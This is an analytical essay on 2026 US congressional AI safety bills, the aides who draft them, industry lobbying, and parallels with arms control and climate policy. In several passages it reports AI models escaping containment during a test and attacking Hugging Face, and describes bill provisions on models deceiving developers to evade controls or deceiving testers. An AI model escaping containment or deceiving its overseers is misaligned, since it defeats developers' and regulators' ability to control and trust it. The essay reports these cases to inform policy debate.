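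Several Democrats want to create more of these jobs. John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked the two candidates for Senate majority leader to consider a select committee on AI with "power and resources" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). One of the candidates, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, proposed a joint committee of both chambers (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, 2026). Elissa Slotkin of Michigan wants one modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (Newsweek, *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, 2026). The atomic energy committee could send bills to the floor, which the House climate committee of 2019 could not, but it also ended up promoting the industry it oversaw.

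### What the bills would do

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up a programme in the Energy Department to evaluate advanced AI systems and inform federal oversight. Hawley called the bill "pretty modest" in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026).

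Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in late June 2026, would require companies to report certain dangerous incidents, such as a model trying to evade human oversight, to the Commerce Department within seven days. In the most serious cases the department would have to inform Congress within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS. PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* puts the maximum fine at $2 million per violation, with each further day counting as a separate offence. A company that hid one incident for 30 days past the deadline could therefore owe up to about $60 million.

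About a month later OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of containment during an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, then introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their models and would let the government order a shutdown in the face of catastrophic risk, according to MacKenzie's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*. Companies would also have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve evidence for investigators, including the model itself, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Representative Lieu's office.

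The longest proposal was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published on 4 June. It would have required large developers to undergo outside safety audits twice a year. In return, it would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

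On 23 July Obernolte, with Trahan among the cosponsors, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a revised version of the draft's provisions on the Commerce Department. According to *What They're Saying*, from Representative Trahan's office, the act overrides fewer state laws than the draft and has sharper rules on audits and reporting. The largest developers would publish safety plans, submit to independent audits and report critical safety incidents to a new under secretary of commerce.

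The definition of those incidents is unusually broad. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, counts four triggers, three of which require no harm to anybody:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this
- the developer loses control of a model

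The essay says any escape from a test environment would have to be reported within 72 hours, but notes that this is not a lawyer's reading. Irwin wrote in October that Moran's reporting bill was the only one that would have forced OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack. The FRONTIER Act did not exist then, but it would probably cover such an attack too.

In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, began talks with Cruz and the Republican leader, John Thune. They were responding mainly to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving AI could end in human extinction. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that a bill might appear within a week. A day later, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) described a plan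 that would give developers a "duty of care" to design products that prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models, with federal courts involved. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

By 16 September the window for passing anything before the midterms was "essentially shut", according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Two weeks later the bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Cruz as saying that any markup "would have to be during a lame duck", the session between the election and the new Congress.

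| Proposal | Department involved | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy | Sponsors asked leaders for a vote in September |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft | Commerce | Partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Commerce | Pending in the House |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Pending in the House |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce | Pending in the House |
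| Klobuchar-Cruz-Thune talks | Not public | Stalled, with no agreed bill by late September |

Different committees oversee different departments, so a bill that gives the work to the Energy Department involves different aides than one that gives it to the Commerce Department. Both groups of aides may claim responsibility for the subject.

Eleven AI bills of various kinds cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Committee approval has not been the main obstacle in the House. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the Speaker, Mike Johnson, had signalled that the House would not act before the election. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill still pending when this Congress ends in January.

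### Who wrote them

Published accounts of these bills name the sponsors but almost never the aides. Rozen's sources on the Senate draft were unnamed Senate aides and a lobbyist "involved in the negotiations", so at least one person from outside Congress took part in them. It is not clear whom the lobbyist represented.

The FRONTIER Act has the best-documented history. Its sponsors spent seven weeks collecting comments on their draft. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who supported the bill, credited "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" with improving it, according to Capitol Releases. An institute that promotes AI auditing said the new text included much of the feedback on the draft. Several groups still wanted changes, such as keeping state laws in force until federal replacements are ready. Most of this evidence comes from a press release in which Trahan's office collected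 praise, so it contains little about objections the sponsors ignored.

The June House draft included an older bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would give the Commerce Department's AI testing centre a permanent basis in law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, first introduced the bill in 2024. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it, but Cruz and a few other Republicans resisted adding it to the yearly defence bill. Cantwell and Young reintroduced it in February 2026, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026).

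Former aides also work on these bills from outside. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation* lists Doug Calidas, once Klobuchar's chief of staff, as a lobbyist for that AI safety group. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), which he wrote with three others, proposed a national system for reporting AI incidents two years before Moran's bill. The proposed system was voluntary, whereas Moran's is compulsory, and there is no proof that Moran's staff used the proposal. But Calidas's group has endorsed the Kill Switch Act, and Klobuchar, his former employer, led the Senate talks. Studies of former aides found that clients pay for this sort of connection.

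AI companies have also lobbied and drafted legislation. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that OpenAI emailed congressional offices on 9 September, urging them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation". Anthropic circulated a complete bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Under that bill, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that catastrophe was imminent, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026). The Senate negotiators had been discussing a role for courts a month earlier. Either side might have borrowed the idea from the other, or they might have thought of it separately.

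Some of the most important choices are in clauses that few people will read. The FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations to audit AI companies, so somebody has to decide which ones qualify. In the LessWrong forum post *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, ethanelasky (2026) says that people involved in writing bills described several possible conditions. Evaluators might have to be for-profit, avoid hiring people who had recently left AI companies, or refuse money from funders linked to those companies. Such conditions could exclude METR, a nonprofit that is one of the best-known evaluators. The conversations took place under a rule against naming the speakers, so nobody else can check this account. A rule against hiring from AI companies would help keep evaluators independent but would also shut out people with relevant expertise, and an aide who covers six subjects may hear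 only one of these arguments.

### The bill that lost its sponsor

In April 2024 Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and Senators Jack Reed of Rhode Island, Jerry Moran of Kansas and Angus King of Maine published a framework for preventing extreme risks from AI. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Reed's office, calls it the first congressional framework to deal only with such risks. The framework proposed federal oversight of the hardware, development and release of the most advanced models, to stop people from using them to make biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons.

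On 19 December 2024, about two weeks before Romney retired from the Senate, the group and Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire introduced the framework as a bill. It would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Hassan's office. AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* lists no action on the bill after its introduction. The bill died when that Congress ended, and none of the four remaining sponsors appears to have introduced it again.

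Any of the four could have done so, which means Romney's retirement is only part of the explanation. But his office had done much of the work. The senators had asked the public to email comments on the framework to Romney's office, which closed when he left. Reed, King, Hassan and Jerry Moran all had other priorities, and apparently nobody made sure one of them would take over. Lugar's threat reduction work had suffered in a similar way in 2013. Cantwell and Young, by contrast, were still in the Senate to revive their 2024 bill.

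The Romney text would have needed rewriting anyway, because it dealt with people misusing AI, while the 2026 bills also deal with models that escape their developers' control. Like the Romney text, the FRONTIER Act proposes a specialist office in the Commerce Department, though the idea may have come from somewhere else.

### Working conditions compared with the older cases

Arms control and climate aides could also earn more outside Congress, but AI companies offer salaries and shares far beyond what Congress can pay. Many of the people who best understand the technology already work for those companies. In the 1980s, by contrast, aides could get independent advice on nuclear weapons and the climate from universities and government scientists.

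Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) counts more than 100 former senior officials who have gone to AI industry companies. The project campaigns against corporate influence and defines the industry broadly to include consultants and investment firms. Its figure covers the executive branch, and there is no similar count for congressional aides. Still, the same companies would be obvious employers for an aide who had spent several years on AI bills. In the other direction, one of Blumenthal's fellows came to Congress straight from OpenAI, according to Feedbagel's *How a billionaire backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

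**Lobbying.** Meta spent $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, Google spent $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million, though not all of it concerned AI. Max Moran writes in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (2026) that six large technology companies employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, or about 357. Weiss also faced a determined industry, but he could often check its technical claims himself. Until Congress closed it in 1995, aides could also turn to the Office of Technology Assessment, a congressional research agency that studied acid rain among other subjects. Its nearest replacement, a team of a little over 100 in the Government Accountability Office, covers all of science and technology.

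**Trips.** In May 2026 a technology industry nonprofit flew a dozen aides to Austin for three days of tours, dinners and briefings with companies including Google, Nvidia and Dell. Shaw (2026) reports in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that the group included senior counsels from the House subcommittee that oversees AI and Lieu's legislative director. Obernolte and Trahan published their 269-page draft four days after the aides returned. It must have been nearly finished before the trip, so the timing proves little. The funding is a better reason for concern. The Austin hosts were lobbying on the rules these aides would help to write, whereas the Aspen Institute seminars for members of Congress around 1990 relied on foundations that did not sell weapons.

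McDaniel (2026) reports in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most advanced tools* that Senate offices may use chatbots but not the more advanced AI tools that the safety debate is mostly about. There may be good security reasons for this, but it means an aide may be drafting rules for AI agents without having used one at work. Staff of the old atomic energy committee had access to nuclear secrets, and the law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee informed. No general law yet requires AI companies to tell Congress about dangerous incidents, though Moran's bill would.

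**How quickly knowledge dates.** METR tracks the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that an AI model can complete half the time. METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, finds that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks. If the trend continued through a two-year Congress, the length would grow by a factor of

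2^(24 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 100.

It would have grown by more than a third in the seven weeks between the Obernolte-Trahan draft and the FRONTIER Act. The median House professional staff member in the decade to 2016 had been in post for about two years. A staff member who learned on arrival what AI systems can do could therefore be badly out of date before the next Congress.

Knowledge went out of date more slowly for Edward Levine, the Senate treaty specialist. Missiles stayed in their silos for decades, and what he learned about monitoring SALT II was still useful when he worked on New START. Some of what an AI aide knows ages quickly, but other knowledge lasts much longer, such as how to write a reporting duty that a company can't avoid, which Commerce Department officials are competent, and what Cruz's office will accept. Leon Billings knew nothing about the environment when he started, yet he helped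 write a law that covered pollutants nobody had listed.

### Attention without a trough

Voters currently care about AI risk, which gives staff working on it an advantage that arms control aides lacked for most of their careers. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, October 2026). *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) cites a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Newsweek cites Quinnipiac findings that 91% want safety guardrails and 74% do not trust the leaders of AI companies.

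More than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, as Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) note in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*. The question asked about AI and data centres together, and some of those voters were probably thinking about electricity bills.

Even with this much attention, Congress did not pass a law in September. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, and Johnson warned against smothering innovation. The senators also began their talks after Coxon had resigned, with an election less than two months away. In 1991, by contrast, the supporters of Nunn-Lugar already had a study, a failed first bill and a network of experts before the deciding week.

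Nobody yet knows how AI risk staff would cope with a long period of low public attention. Most of the AI risk bills in Congress date from 2026, and even the Cantwell-Young bill is only two years old. Weiss spent six years in the minority in the 1980s, sending investigators to the weapons laboratories while public interest in the spread of nuclear weapons was low. An office that hired a fellow because AI was in the news may not replace that person once coverage declines. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, started a caucus on AI safety in November. Their commitment will be easier to judge in a year without an attack by an AI system.

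### Arms control, climate or neither

Slotkin compares AI with nuclear technology, telling Time that the country has experience of taking a dangerous new technology and "putting left and right limits around it." There are good reasons for the comparison. Only a few organisations can build the most advanced AI systems, as only a few governments could build large nuclear arsenals. With both technologies, people worry most about a sudden disaster. Safety also depends on verification, since an evaluator has to judge whether a company's model can do something dangerous, much as Levine had to judge whether the Soviet Union could cheat without being caught. And any firm limit raises the question of what a foreign rival will do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said he would be open to a pause in advanced AI if it were verifiable and included China.

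The comparison with arms control is weaker here because Congress would have to control private companies. Most arms treaties limited weapons that governments owned, and Nunn-Lugar paid a government that had asked for help, whereas AI belongs mainly to American companies that want to sell it. The 1978 law on nuclear exports is a closer match than any treaty because it made private exporters of a useful technology accept conditions on who could buy it. Congress passed that law easily, but the president overruled the regulators in the first hard case.

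The case for climate policy as a precedent rests on the politics of passing a bill. An AI safety law would impose visible costs on a powerful industry to prevent a disaster that may never happen. Drafters keep reusing one another's text, as they did with the carbon bills. Some companies have endorsed regulation while the industry's lobbyists work to weaken it, as happened in 2009. Opponents say limits would give China an advantage, an argument similar to the one that led to the Senate's 95 to 0 vote before Kyoto. Democrats are divided between those who want a compromise and those who want sweeping rules, according to the Miami Herald's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress*.

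Both subjects also involve a fight over state law. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, says the Clean Air Act should be a model for AI law because it sets a federal minimum that states may exceed. The Act does this for power plants and factories. But it generally bars states from setting their own standards for new cars, except for California, whose standards other states may adopt. Both sides of the argument over state AI laws can therefore cite the Act as a precedent.

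AI differs from climate in two important ways. Nearly every business and household produces carbon dioxide, but the FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties would apply to only a handful of developers. That makes it more like the first phase of the acid rain programme, which listed 110 power plants by name. AI has also not yet divided the parties as climate had by May 2010, when Kerry and Lieberman published their bill without a Republican sponsor. Hawley, Obernolte and Nathaniel Moran have all put their names to AI safety bills while a Republican president dismisses the danger. The politics are closer to those of 2003, when John McCain could sponsor a climate bill without much risk to his career. This may not last, since McCain had given up on climate legislation within six years.

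Others would say that neither comparison helps much. Negotiators could count missile launchers and the EPA could measure sulfur dioxide in a chimney, but there is no agreed unit for how dangerous an AI model is, and METR's task lengths are only a rough substitute. Unlike a missile, a model may also deceive the people testing it, which is why the FRONTIER Act lists deception as a reportable incident. AI also affects so many subjects that a single law may be the wrong goal. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert quoted by Newsweek, expects restraints to come partly through product liability and export controls, which already exist.

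These objections are stronger about the technology than about Congress. A contested AI bill will still need 60 votes in the Senate, a sponsor who stays interested and an agency willing to enforce it. The older cases remain the best evidence on those points. They are least useful as a guide to timing. Congress took ten years to agree on acid rain, and the law it passed still covered many of the power plants that had caused the problem when the debate began. An AI bill that took even two years would apply mostly to systems that did not exist when drafting started.
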